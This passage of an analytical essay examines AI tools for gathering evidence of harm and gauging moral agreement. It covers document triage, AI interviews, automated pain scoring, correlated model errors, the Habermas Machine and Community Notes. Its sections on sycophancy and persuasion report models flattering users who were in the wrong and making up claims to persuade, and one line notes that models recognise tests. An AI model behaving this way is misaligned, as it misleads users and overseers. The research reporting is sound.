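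Somebody also has to decide which of the many pages people will read. HRDAG (2026) describes training small models to pick out the pages that deserve a human reviewer or a more expensive LLM. To find training examples, the group searched for telltale wording, such as "internal affairs" or the heading of a memo, because a random sample would have been mostly irrelevant pages. Selecting pages this way saves a lot of work, but a notice in unusual wording may never reach a reviewer, so it is worth reading some pages at random as well, even if most are irrelevant.

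An LLM can also copy a file correctly and still pass on a false account. HRDAG's Tarak Shah noticed many cases in which someone died after officers used force, for example by holding him face down, but the official cause of death was something like "acute drug toxicity". In California the medical examiner may belong to the sheriff's department. A model that extracts the cause of death without error will reproduce such findings thousands of times, much as Victorian registrars wrote "typhus" for people who had gone hungry. The misconduct category is similarly limited because it generally includes only officers whose own agencies found against them.

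The database makes such patterns easier to notice and question. A search returns only documents that contain the user's exact words, and users can open the original file to check what happened without relying on the model.

### Interviews with 81,000 people

An AI interviewer can ask people directly, whereas police files record what officials wrote down. Interviewing thousands of people this way costs little more than interviewing a few. Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, first tried this in 2025 with 1,250 professionals. ETCentric's *Anthropic Interviewer Explores Claude Users’ Views About AI* reports that 1,000 came from the general workforce, 125 were creative professionals and 125 were scientists. Claude interviewed each person and adapted its questions to their answers. According to Anthropic, a separate AI tool then grouped the transcripts into themes and calculated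 the percentage of people who had raised each one.

The company compared some of these answers with its records of how people use Claude. About 65 percent of the professionals said AI mainly helped them with their work, and 35 percent said it mainly did the work for them. In the usage records, the split was roughly even. The two groups were not the same people, and some may have reworked Claude's output afterwards, which might explain some of the gap. But even a faithful summary of an interview contains only what people chose to tell.

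In December 2025 Anthropic invited Claude users in general to talk to Claude about AI. *What 81,000 people want from AI* presents the hopes and fears of the nearly 81,000 who took part, from 159 countries and in 70 languages. A random sample of humanity that size would have a margin of error of about a third of a percentage point. But these participants already used Claude and chose to talk to it about AI. Someone who had lost a job to AI and wanted nothing more to do with it was unlikely to be among them, and adding more participants of the same kind would not change that. In 1936 an American magazine, the *Literary Digest*, received about 2.4 million replies to a postal poll and wrongly predicted that Franklin Roosevelt would lose the presidential election, which he won with 61 percent of the vote.

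*Qualitative Researchers Point Out The Limitations of AI's Contributions* (Social Science Space, 2026) also questions the method itself, stressing that qualitative research aims to understand people's lived experience and that collecting words is only part of it. A good interviewer may notice that a worker stops talking whenever the foreman walks past. Clarkson got much of his evidence by going to the docks, seeing who was afraid and coming back later. A text conversation loses most of this, and a table of themes then loses the order and context in which people said things. Percentages will also give almost no weight to one person's unusual complaint, even if it is the most important thing in the collection.

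On the other hand, some people tell a machine things they would hide from a stranger, and no team of human interviewers could have worked in 70 languages at this price. The method seems best for finding complaints that nobody had thought to ask about. Researchers would still need a representative sample to estimate how common those complaints are, and somebody would have to check any claim of serious harm.

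### Pain in a mouse's face

Animals cannot describe their pain, but their faces change when they feel it. In 2010 Dale Langford, Jeffrey Mogil and colleagues published the Mouse Grimace Scale. An observer looks at a picture of a mouse and gives 0, 1 or 2 points to each of five features: narrowed eyes, bulging nose, bulging cheeks, ear position and whisker position. The average is the mouse's score. Researchers have since made similar scales for at least ten mammal species, according to the review *Behavioral assessment of pain in rodents*.

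Mice can't report pain, so researchers test the score on mice that they have good reason to think are in pain. Langford and colleagues filmed mice before and after injecting dilute acid into the belly. Observers who didn't know when each picture was taken could tell the two sets apart 97 percent of the time when the video was in high definition. Morphine brought the scores back down. A change that appears with an injury and disappears with a painkiller is probably a sign of pain, but other things can change a mouse's face too. In 2015 Amy Miller and colleagues found that an anaesthetic alone could raise the scores in one strain of mice.

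Scoring grimaces by hand is slow, and tired observers make mistakes, so researchers have trained neural networks to do it. *Deep Learning-Based Grimace Scoring Is Comparable to Human Scoring* tested one such system, DeepMGS, on mice with a migraine-like condition. It judged individual features correctly 70 to 90 percent of the time, and its total scores correlated at 0.83 with those of an experienced observer. It told pain from no pain about as well as that observer and better than apprentices. Arnold, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2023) extended the approach to rats in *An automated rat grimace scale for the assessment of pain*. Laboratories now use such systems in ordinary experiments, although *Evaluation of Spontaneous Pain in a Monosodium Iodoacetate-Induced Mouse Model of Osteoarthritis*, published in September 2026, still used human scoring alongside automated scoring.

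Software that agrees with a human observer is reliable, but not necessarily valid. The networks learn from pictures that people have scored, and *PainSeeker* (2025) warns that the scorers' subjectivity inevitably affects the scores. If observers mistake a sleepy mouse for one in pain, the software will learn to make the same mistake consistently. Testing the software on injured and treated animals is a better check, because the researchers know what they did to each animal without looking at its face.

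A low score is also weaker evidence than a high one. The facial signs often fade within about 48 hours of an operation, while the pain may last longer. Someone relying on the camera alone could conclude that an animal with chronic pain was comfortable. The scales don't work for animals such as insects, whose faces can't move in this way.

Where the scale does work, moving from the evidence to a moral judgment takes less inference than with kilns, because the camera shows the victim rather than a building. A keeper who sees a high score can give the animal a painkiller and check again. The score is also relevant to whether the experiment should have taken place, but it cannot settle that question.

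### Simulated respondents

Some researchers have an LLM answer surveys in place of the people concerned, instead of interviewing them. They describe a person to it, such as a 40-year-old black woman from Ohio who votes Democrat, and ask how she would reply. Other uses of AI in this section start from some trace of the victim or the place, but this one uses only the description and what the LLM learned in training.

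The best case for using AI to predict how people will respond comes from survey experiments. Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 American survey experiments, and its predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85. Such predictions would help a researcher choose which of twenty messages to test on real people.

LLMs did much worse at standing in for particular groups. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (2025), Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson compared four models, including GPT-4, with 3,200 people. When a model answered as a member of a group, such as a person with impaired vision, its answers were often closer to what outsiders imagined such people would say than to what members of the group said. The answers were also less varied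 than people's. The researchers attribute both problems to training. Online text rarely identifies its author, so a model learns what outsiders say about a group along with what its members say. Training also rewards the most likely answer, which makes unusual ones rarer.

More information about each person helps only a little. In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (2025), Tianyi Peng and colleagues gave an LLM long records of Americans' earlier answers and had it predict the same people's answers in 19 new studies. The answers of these simulated "twins" had an average correlation of only about 0.2 with the people's own answers, and again varied less. Newer models may do better, but somebody would have to test them on the group and question at issue.

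That is hardest for the people a moral instrument most needs to reach. More than 90 percent of the workers in the Sindh surveys had no formal education, so few of them can have written anything that an LLM could be trained on. An LLM answering on their behalf would rely mainly on what journalists, charities and officials had written.

David Broska, Michael Howes and Austin van Loon defend a more limited use in *The Mixed Subjects Design* (2025), in which researchers ask real people as well and use their answers to correct the LLM's:

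corrected estimate = LLM's average for everyone + (real average − LLM's average) for the people interviewed

Suppose an LLM predicts that 20 percent of the 10,000 workers on a list would report threats. Researchers then interview 400 of them, drawn at random, and 35 percent report threats. The LLM had predicted 22 percent for those 400, so the corrected estimate is 20 + (35 − 22) = 33 percent. If the LLM predicts individual answers well, this estimate is more precise than one based on the 400 interviews alone. If it predicts them badly, the estimate depends almost entirely on the interviews. Either way, interviewers have to go to the kilns and talk to workers where the owner can't hear them.

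## How AI systems can create agreement without evidence

An investigator who has a brick kiln's records but can't get inside might give the records to nine AI systems and ask each one whether the workers are held there by force. If the systems tend to make the same mistakes, nine answers of yes may be little stronger as evidence than one. AI systems can also produce agreement by giving verdicts that people defer to, telling users what they want to hear, or arguing people into a view. The result can be manufactured consensus, which is agreement that comes from the instrument or its operators and not from evidence that people could check and reject.

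People can give a new answer without changing their minds. The answer is better evidence of a changed belief if they give it in private and still give it weeks later. Few experiments on AI and moral judgment have tested for both.

### Models that make the same mistakes

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 LLMs 100 open-ended requests based on real user queries and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. They used software to score how similar two answers were in meaning, with 1 for identical answers. When different models answered the same request, the average score for each pair of models was between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, the models mostly wrote that time is a river.

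Jiang and colleagues used answers to unrelated requests as their baseline, and such answers are bound to differ. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) used a harder test, comparing answers to the same request that expressed different ideas. Between 20 and 32 percent of these pairs still had similarity scores above 0.8, a level the first study had treated as a sign of convergence. The original pairs passed that level two to three times as often, so some real similarity remains. But neither study gave the requests to people, who may also produce similar answers, such as comparing time to a river.

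Models that write similar prose don't necessarily make the same errors. Shared errors are easier to measure on questions with known answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. Some of that gap probably comes from wrong answers that would tempt anybody. More worryingly, the more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them.

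*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine models from seven developers read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judge whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. It compared their answers with labels that a hundred people had already given each pair. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine votes worth about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, compared with about 0.02 percent if their errors had been independent. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

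By the same calculation, panels of ten people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, depending on the set of questions. The comparison favours people somewhat, because Kohli counted an answer as wrong when it differed from what most people had said. Still, on Kohli's figures, an investigator could have added any number of models of this kind without getting the equivalent of more than about 2.6 independent votes.

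An obvious remedy is to use models from different families. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested it on 15 models that judged whether statements were true. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false statements that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share that both accept is:

p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)]

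Suppose that each model accepts 20 percent of false statements.

| Correlation of errors | False statements both accept |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0% |
| 0.26 | 8.2% |
| 0.36 | 9.8% |

In the experiment, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With a second method of reading judgments from the models' internal activity, that share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent. The formula shows why it is better to improve each model's accuracy than to lower the correlation. If each model in the example accepted 10 percent of false statements instead of 20, both would accept only 4.2 percent, even at the higher correlation.

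Gorbett and colleagues also devised a check that needs no answer key. Someone asks two models whether 61 is smaller than 72 and, separately, whether it is larger. If both models say yes to both questions, they must share an error. The check would work on contradictory moral claims too, but it can't catch models that answer both questions wrong, because those answers are consistent with each other.

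### Similar verdicts and fewer reasons

Moral questions have no answer key, so researchers can measure how often models agree but not how often they are wrong together. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) had three people and three leading models judge each of 500 short cases. On average, pairs of models gave the same verdict 91 percent of the time, and pairs of people 88 percent. The models' reasons were much more alike than the people's. On everyday cases, the judges also picked from a list the moral principles an action broke, such as honesty or keeping promises. The overlap between two models' choices averaged 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.42 for two people.

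*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in 1,618 real dilemmas from an online advice forum. The ten values that models cited most often, led by autonomy and care, made up 82 percent of all the values they mentioned, while people's top ten made up only 35 percent. Thousands of commenters will mention more things than ten models can, and some of what they mention may be irrelevant. But the models also reflected disagreement poorly. They matched people's verdicts well when nearly everyone agreed. When people were evenly split, even the best models often settled on one answer, usually that the action was acceptable.

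A unanimous panel of models is therefore weak evidence that a moral question is settled. It is most misleading on the questions that divide people most, because a user who sees only the models' verdicts will not learn that anyone disagrees.

### Deferring to a machine's verdict

Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl reported in 2023 that ChatGPT gave arguments both for and against sacrificing one person to save five when they asked it more than once. They showed each of 767 Americans one of these answers, then asked them to judge such a case. People's verdicts moved towards whichever advice they had read, even when they knew it came from a chatbot. Yet 80 percent said they would have given the same verdict without the advice.

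Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, compared the influence of an AI with that of a crowd. The researchers, who work at a laboratory of the Russian bank Sberbank, randomly assigned 165 people to four groups. Everyone judged 18 dilemmas in which an action would usually save several people but sacrifice one, rating the action from "completely unacceptable" to "absolutely necessary". One group judged alone. A second joined a video call with six actors, who all gave the same scripted answer before or after the real participant spoke. A third heard a robotic voice give an answer, and a fourth heard the voice give an answer with a sentence or two of justification. Participants thought the voice belonged to an AI system, but a human assistant was playing recordings.

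On 12 of the dilemmas, the researchers scripted answers that they expected most participants to reject. Participants gave their own answer aloud, then wrote it on a private form.

| Source of influence | Distance from the "predicted" answer (lower means more conformity) | Spoken answers that differed from the private form |
|---|---|---|
| Six people | 1.12 | 56% |
| AI with reasons | 1.23 | 2.6% |
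| AI without reasons | 1.56 | 0.8% |

The two AI groups differed by 0.8 standard deviations, which is a large gap. The difference between the group whose AI gave reasons and the group that faced six people was small enough to be chance. The six people seem mainly to have changed what participants said in public, since more than half of those participants' spoken answers did not match what they wrote down. People who had listened to the AI nearly always wrote what they had said.

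Venerina and colleagues infer that the AI's reasons genuinely changed people's moral judgments. The matching forms suggest that these people were not pretending, but they filled in the forms right after speaking, and nobody asked them again later. Because the experiment had no group in which a person gave reasons, it can't separate deference to a machine from the effect of an argument. However, the AI that gave no reasons had less influence, which suggests that the argument mattered. In interviews, one participant who had heard only the verdicts called the AI "a soulless machine". Another, who had heard the reasons, assumed that moral norms had been "uploaded into him". Naming a principle adds no facts about the case, but it may make the speaker sound like an expert.

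A more basic problem is that the paper describes its measure of conformity inconsistently. It treats closeness to the "predicted" answers as conformity, but says those answers came from the people who judged alone, whom the script was meant to contradict. If that is literally true, closeness to the predicted answers would mean that people had resisted the script. The earlier experiment is better evidence that chatbot advice changes people's moral answers, though neither experiment shows that the change lasts.

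### Telling each side it is right

Sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, can leave two people further apart while each believes that a neutral judge agrees with them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested eleven AI models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that all of these writers were in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51 percent of cases on average.

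Cheng and colleagues then asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot, which the researchers had made sycophantic for some of them and not for others. After eight rounds of messages, people who had used the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than the others did. They were also half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in another experiment, in which 804 people read about an invented conflict and imagined that it was theirs. In both experiments, people trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and thought its answers were better, which gives companies a reason to keep chatbots sycophantic. The version published in *Science* in 2026 reports three experiments with a total of 2,405 people and reaches the same conclusion.

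The participants were judging their own quarrels, so their answers probably reflect what they believed at that moment. But the researchers measured willingness to apologise, not whether anyone apologised. They also compared the flattering chatbot with one that did not flatter and had no group without a chatbot, so part of the difference may come from the non-flattering chatbot making people doubt themselves.

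In a more direct test, Klem and Peters (*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, 2026) gave four models 1,000 conflicts, once from each party's point of view, and asked each time whether the writer was at fault. DeepSeek cleared both parties in 82 percent of conflicts through its API, the interface for programmers, but in only 43 percent through its public version. ChatGPT, by contrast, cleared both parties more often in its public version, by 24 percentage points. Most research on sycophancy uses the API, so its findings can be a poor guide to what ordinary users experience.

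The models could choose only between "at fault" and "not at fault", so a model whose judgment was that neither person had done wrong would also have cleared both. Even so, rates this high should worry anyone who wants to use a chatbot's popularity as evidence. If a company asked two people in a quarrel whether its chatbot had judged them fairly, each might say yes even though it had told them opposite things.

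### Arguing people into a view

The best evidence that AI can change what people believe comes from research on politics. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 people in Britain. Nineteen LLMs argued for positions on 707 political issues, and participants rated their agreement on a scale from 0 to 100. Talking to a model changed people's views 41 to 52 percent more than reading a short message written by one. More than a third of the conversations' effect remained a month later.

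The researchers then tried to find out what made a model persuasive. Tailoring its arguments to the individual helped very little, and larger models were only modestly more persuasive. Extra training for persuasion increased the persuasive effect by up to 51 percent, and a well-chosen instruction increased it by up to 27 percent. The most effective instruction was to present a lot of facts and evidence.

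This result seems to conflict with Kalla and Broockman's finding that canvassers who used only arguments did not change people's minds about immigrants or transgender people. One possible reason is that a model can answer almost any objection with a relevant fact, which few canvassers can do. Another is that people started with weaker opinions on many of the 707 issues.

Many of the models' claims were wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 of them and found that the methods that made a model more persuasive also tended to make it less accurate. For example, the share of accurate claims from one version of GPT-4o fell from 78 to 62 percent when it was told to present facts. When the researchers combined the most persuasive methods, the conversations moved people's views by about 16 points, and nearly 30 percent of the claims were inaccurate.

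Telling a model to use deceptive information made it no more persuasive, so the false claims do not seem to have been what persuaded people. More likely, a model pressed for many facts runs out of accurate ones and starts making them up. A listener can't easily tell the true claims from the false ones during a conversation, and may end up with a sincere and fairly lasting belief that rests partly on false claims.

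AI systems can also persuade people by giving them evidence they can look up. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had GPT-4 Turbo discuss conspiracy theories with 2,190 Americans who believed in one. Their belief fell by about a fifth on average, and the effect had not faded two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated all but one true.

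Both studies measured beliefs about policy or fact. Many of the political issues had a moral side, but neither study tested whether people's moral principles had changed. Someone may come to support a higher minimum wage because they now think it eliminates fewer jobs, while their concern for poor workers stays the same.

A widely used AI model can make a factual error hard to notice. Suppose it persuades a million people to accept the same policy. A pollster would find a million sincere supporters, but their agreement would be little more evidence for the policy than the model's recommendation alone, because they all got their reasons from the model.

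### Statements written for a group

Some AI systems have agreement as their stated purpose. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the best-known example in *Science* in 2024 and named it the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It helps a small group, usually of about five people, to write a joint statement on a question such as whether to lower the voting age:

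1. Each member privately writes an opinion.
2. One LLM reads all the opinions and drafts several candidate statements.
3. A second model predicts, from each member's opinion, how that person would rank the candidates.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and selects a winner.
5. The members read the winning statement and write criticisms of it.
6. The system drafts new candidates that take account of the criticisms and selects among them in the same way. The members then give their verdict on the result.

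The voting rule picks any statement that would beat each of the others in a two-way vote, so it does little to protect a minority. Suppose the second model predicts that three members will rank the candidates A, B, C and the other two will rank them C, B, A. Statement A beats both of its rivals by three votes to two, although two members rank it last and nobody ranks B last. Dissenters therefore have to rely on what the first model writes and on the round of criticism for protection.

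Tessler and colleagues analysed the texts and found that the first statements reflected majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to their numbers, while the revised ones gave extra weight to the minority's criticisms. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time. They stated their own positions before and after the process, and agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points. On an evenly divided question, that is equivalent to about four people in 100 changing sides.

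Participants preferred the machine's statements, but that is a judgment about a text and does not show that anyone changed their mind. The shift in their stated positions is better evidence, but it is small. Some participants may have moved a little to be cooperative, because they knew the exercise was meant to find common ground.

A group can endorse a statement without resolving its dispute. Kiln owners and workers might accept that "workers should be free to leave, and employers should be able to recover fair debts" and still disagree about whether a worker who owes money is allowed to go home tonight. If an AI system searches for wording everyone will accept, its search favors statements like this.

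*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises several published criticisms. Volpe objects that Habermas did not think deliberation should aim at consensus, so a machine that optimises for it may undermine people's freedom to work out their own views together. Palomo Hernández argues that the choice of training data, goal and voting rule builds in a view of what deliberation is for. The operators make these choices, and participants who see only the finished statement can't easily challenge them.

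If the second model wrongly predicts that people will dislike a draft, they never see it. Jiang and colleagues found that models trained to predict people's preferences did worse on answers about which people disagreed. The Habermas Machine makes a separate prediction for each person, which should help, but the preferences of people with unusual opinions are still likely to be the hardest to predict.

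*Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) identifies another limit, which is that the Habermas Machine does not inform participants and assumes they are already informed. Participants can learn from one another's reasons, but if five people share a false belief about brick kilns, nothing in the process will correct it. Their joint statement may even make the belief look more credible.

Tessler and colleagues later suggested, in *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), that common ground can also include a clear account of a dispute, in which the group agrees on one point and records its disagreement on another. That would answer much of the objection about vague wording if the system's operators reward it for describing disagreements accurately.

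*Habermolt* (2026) proposes that AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, because participants in the Habermas Machine must still read, write and come back as the discussion develops. This could let far more people take part. But if the representatives run on similar models, they may agree because they share the same errors and favour the same few values. The people they represent might not have changed their minds, or even read the arguments.

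## Requirements for an AI instrument that preserves disagreement

An AI system that gathers evidence of harm should let people check its findings and disagree with them. The successes and failures of older instruments suggest seven requirements, each of which needs a test that the system could fail.

| Requirement | Test |
|---|---|
| Every claim leads to a named record or witness | Outsiders look up a random sample of claims |
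| The system is accurate where people already know the answer | Testers mix in cases that inspectors have settled |
| Operators publish how often their models are wrong together | Testers measure the correlation of errors on the settled cases |
| Results show the spread of opinion, with minority reasons | Members of each minority judge the summary of their view |
| Opponents can examine what lies behind a result | Testers plant errors and see whether opponents find them |
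| A public record lists every correction | Testers report proven errors and time the response |
| The system moves people towards true claims more easily than towards false ones | Testers have it argue for both and compare |

### A hypothetical inquiry into care homes

Suppose a health authority pays for 200 care homes and suspects that some sedate residents with dementia so that fewer staff can manage the night shift. Suppose also that an AI system reads medication charts and staff rotas, interviews relatives and carers, and flags 44 homes.

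Each claim about a home links to a dated chart or a transcript. Outsiders check 200 claims and find that the cited record does not support 12 of them. That is 6 percent, above the 2 percent limit the authority set beforehand, so the system fails. A carer who reports her employer may need to stay anonymous in public, but the Bryce committee's example shows the danger of hiding names from everybody, so an independent examiner should hold them. A named investigator should also sign the finding on each home, because, as Sparrow and Flenady argue in *The Testimony Gap* (2025), a machine's "assertions" can justify belief or action only where people accept responsibility for them.

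To check accuracy, testers mix in charts from 40 other homes that inspectors have already visited unannounced. The system flags 17 of the 20 homes where inspectors found improper sedation and 3 of the 20 where they found none. If only 20 of the authority's 200 homes are at fault, the same error rates would produce 17 correct flags and 27 false ones. The flags would help inspectors decide where to go first, but the authority should not publish them, because most would be false accusations. Current models also often recognise tests, so the system may do better on these known cases than in real use.

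Five models from different companies agree on most of the flags, but their errors on the 40 known cases have a correlation of 0.4, so their five votes provide about as much evidence as two independent ones. That estimate is rough because there are so few known cases, but the authority would still probably learn more from pharmacies' delivery records than from a sixth model reading the same charts.

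No inspector can settle whether such sedation is ever acceptable, so the system should report what people think and why. Of the 300 people it interviews, 62 percent say it never is. Another 27 percent would accept it if a resident might get hurt and the family agreed. The other 11 percent, mostly night carers, say one person cannot keep thirty residents safe in any other way. The summary "most people oppose sedation" would omit the carers' reason, which is also a clue to the cause. Most of the carers reject the system's account of their view when they read it, because it describes sedation as "convenient" for them, and this counts as another failure of the system. Testers also slip in an invented transcript in which a resident describes being held down, and check whether this single complaint reaches the final report.

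The homes' owners are strongly motivated to look for false accusations, and residents' relatives to look for homes the system missed. Both groups should get the code, the instructions given to the models, and the records with residents' names removed. Jarvis could expose the errors in the 1840 census only because it gave figures for every town. An examiner can test whether this access is sufficient by planting ten errors in a copy of the inquiry and giving it to the owners. If they find only two, they need more detail.

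Letting opponents question the system is a weak safeguard. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) found that models defended their moral reasoning well against critical questions, but it also reports that the same models failed tests of whether their moral verdicts were coherent. A good defence of a verdict is therefore weak evidence that the model would give the same verdict again.

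If an owner then proves that one chart came from a different home, an outsider should decide on the correction, as the dispute over the 1840 census showed. Testers can submit errors they have already proved and count the days until a correction appears. They can also compare saved copies of the report with the public record to catch unannounced changes.

### The symmetry test

A system could pass all these tests and still be able to persuade people of any claim, true or false. In a symmetry test, volunteers with no opinion about a home discuss it with the system. The system argues to half of them for a claim that inspectors have confirmed, and to the other half for a claim that inspectors have refuted. Researchers ask the volunteers what they believe before the conversation, just after it and a month later, then tell everyone the truth.

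| | Convinced by a true claim | Convinced by a false claim | Chance that a claim is true if it convinced someone |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 40% | 36% | 53% |
| System B | 40% | 8% | 83% |

The last column assumes that half of the claims are true, so the first figure is 40 / (40 + 36). Both systems persuade equally well when they are right. But for someone who learns only that system A convinced a neighbour, the claim is only slightly more likely to be true than false.

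In January 2026 Thomas Costello and colleagues reported an experiment close to this one. About 2,700 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o, which argued for or against it. A version without safeguards raised belief about as much as it lowered it, and the standard version had similar effects. Telling the model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracy theories. A rule about accuracy can therefore create some of the asymmetry the test looks for. Users may also contribute to it, since Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, found limits to people's deference.

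Nobody can say in advance which claim about a moral question is false, but testers can still have the system argue to some people that sedation is sometimes acceptable and to others that it never is. If it persuades as many people of one view as of the other, the agreement it produces is not evidence for either. If it persuades more people of one view, the result is harder to interpret, because either better reasons or an old prejudice could explain the difference.

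### How Community Notes scores agreement

Community Notes, a feature of the social network X (formerly Twitter), is a working system that gives special weight to agreement between people who usually disagree. Users write short notes that correct or add context to misleading posts. Other users rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0), and an algorithm decides which notes everyone will see. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, set out the formula it uses to predict a rating:

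rating = baseline + rater's leniency + note's general helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The algorithm uses only the ratings, with no information about anyone's politics, and searches for the numbers that best reproduce those ratings. People who rate the same notes alike get similar viewpoint numbers, and people who rate them in opposite ways get numbers with opposite signs. When a rater's number and a note's number have the same sign, their product is positive and raises the predicted rating.

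Suppose the baseline is 0.3. Ann has a leniency of 0.1 and a viewpoint of 0.8, and Bob has a leniency of 0 and a viewpoint of −0.8.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| General helpfulness | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Viewpoint | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Ann's predicted rating | 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.45 + 0.08 = 0.93 | 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.10 + 0.40 = 0.90 |
| Bob's predicted rating | 0.3 + 0 + 0.45 − 0.08 = 0.67 | 0.3 + 0 + 0.10 − 0.40 = 0.00 |

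If five people similar to Ann and five similar to Bob rate note A, its average is 0.80. If nine people similar to Ann and one similar to Bob rate note B, its average is 0.81, so a plain vote would put B first. But X requires a general helpfulness of at least 0.40, among other conditions, so A can appear and B cannot.

The algorithm also penalises large numbers, and does so five times as heavily for general helpfulness as for viewpoints. It therefore attributes praise to a shared viewpoint where it can, and a note scores highly on general helpfulness only if people with different viewpoints praise it. The penalty also holds back notes with few ratings. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, shows that the score works out at roughly:

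general helpfulness = a × k / (k + 9)

Here k is the number of ratings, and a is the average rating after subtracting the baseline, leniency and viewpoint match from each. If a is 0.5, the note scores 0.26 after ten ratings and needs 36 to reach 0.40.

### Few notes, late, and fewest where people disagree

The notes that pass seem useful. Wojcik and colleagues, who worked for Twitter, showed misleading posts to a random sample of its users. Those who also saw a note with a high score from the algorithm were about 26 percent less likely to agree with the post, and this effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans.

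But according to Laprevotte, X publishes only about 9 percent of submitted notes, on average 26 hours after the post, and Meta's similar system publishes 6 percent. Earlier research cited in *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that a note attached within 12 hours cut reposts by about half, while one attached after about 48 hours cut them by less than a tenth. Laprevotte also examined some 530,000 unpublished notes that lacked only a high enough helpfulness score, and found that a third would have passed if they had received more ratings like those they already had. AI systems have also been able to write notes since July 2025, but people still rate them, so writing notes faster mostly increases the number waiting for ratings.

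EFCSN, a network of European fact-checkers, points out that Meta showed only 900 notes in the first six months of its American programme, while professional fact-checks labelled about 35 million Facebook posts in the European Union over a similar period. The comparison exaggerates the gap because one fact-check can label many copies of the same claim. EFCSN also has an interest in the comparison, since its members do this fact-checking.

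Agreement between people with opposing views can also break down once a note is displayed. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026) found in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* that 30.2 percent of the notes displayed between 2022 and 2024 later disappeared, more often when the post was about health or politics. After a note appeared, people whose views differed from the note author's rated it down more. Some of this down-rating is organised. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* describes a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate one note as unhelpful. The note lost its "helpful" status about a day later.

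A single viewpoint number may also be too simple. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) fitted the model to 212.9 million ratings and found a second division, largely separate from left and right, which they interpret as trust in institutions. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided people politically, X had published 71.5 percent of those that also caused little division over institutions, but 11.7 percent of those that caused the most. Andreou and Sirivianos acknowledge that some of the unpublished notes may have been worse.

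Meta's Oversight Board, which advises the company on its content rules, raised a more serious problem in March 2026. Its *Community Notes* warns that where one axis does not capture a society's divisions, majority groups could agree on a misleading or harmful note and push minority views aside. In the 1840s, a system that looked for agreement between Northern and Southern whites might have approved false claims about black Americans that were popular with both.

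X has also given raters a reason to conform. In September 2022 it began to score them on whether their ratings matched a note's eventual status, and they need a high enough score to write notes. Alimohammadi and colleagues found that the share of raters on the minority side then fell from 41.6 to 36.2 percent, and that controversial topics attracted relatively fewer notes. Elon Musk bought Twitter that October, which may have changed who took part. However, people who were already rating notes before the change moved further than newcomers did, which is consistent with raters adapting to the rule. Alimohammadi and colleagues would instead give more weight to people whose ratings are consistent, even if they usually disagree with the majority.

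Outsiders could discover these faults because X publishes the algorithm and the data. Community Notes therefore gives opponents better access than most instruments do, but it shows disagreement badly, because a reader who sees no note under a post cannot tell whether nobody wrote one, too few people rated it, or raters were split. In the care-home inquiry, a similar algorithm could pick out factual statements that owners and relatives both accept, but the authority would need another way to present everything else.

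### Models that give more than one answer

Some researchers want language models to present the disagreement themselves. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) distinguishes three ways to do it. An Overton-pluralistic model, named after the range of views a society treats as acceptable (the Overton window), gives the whole range of reasonable answers. A steerable model answers from whichever perspective the user chooses, such as a night carer's. A distributional model gives each answer as often as people in some population do, so if 62 percent of them reject sedation, it rejects sedation 62 percent of the time.

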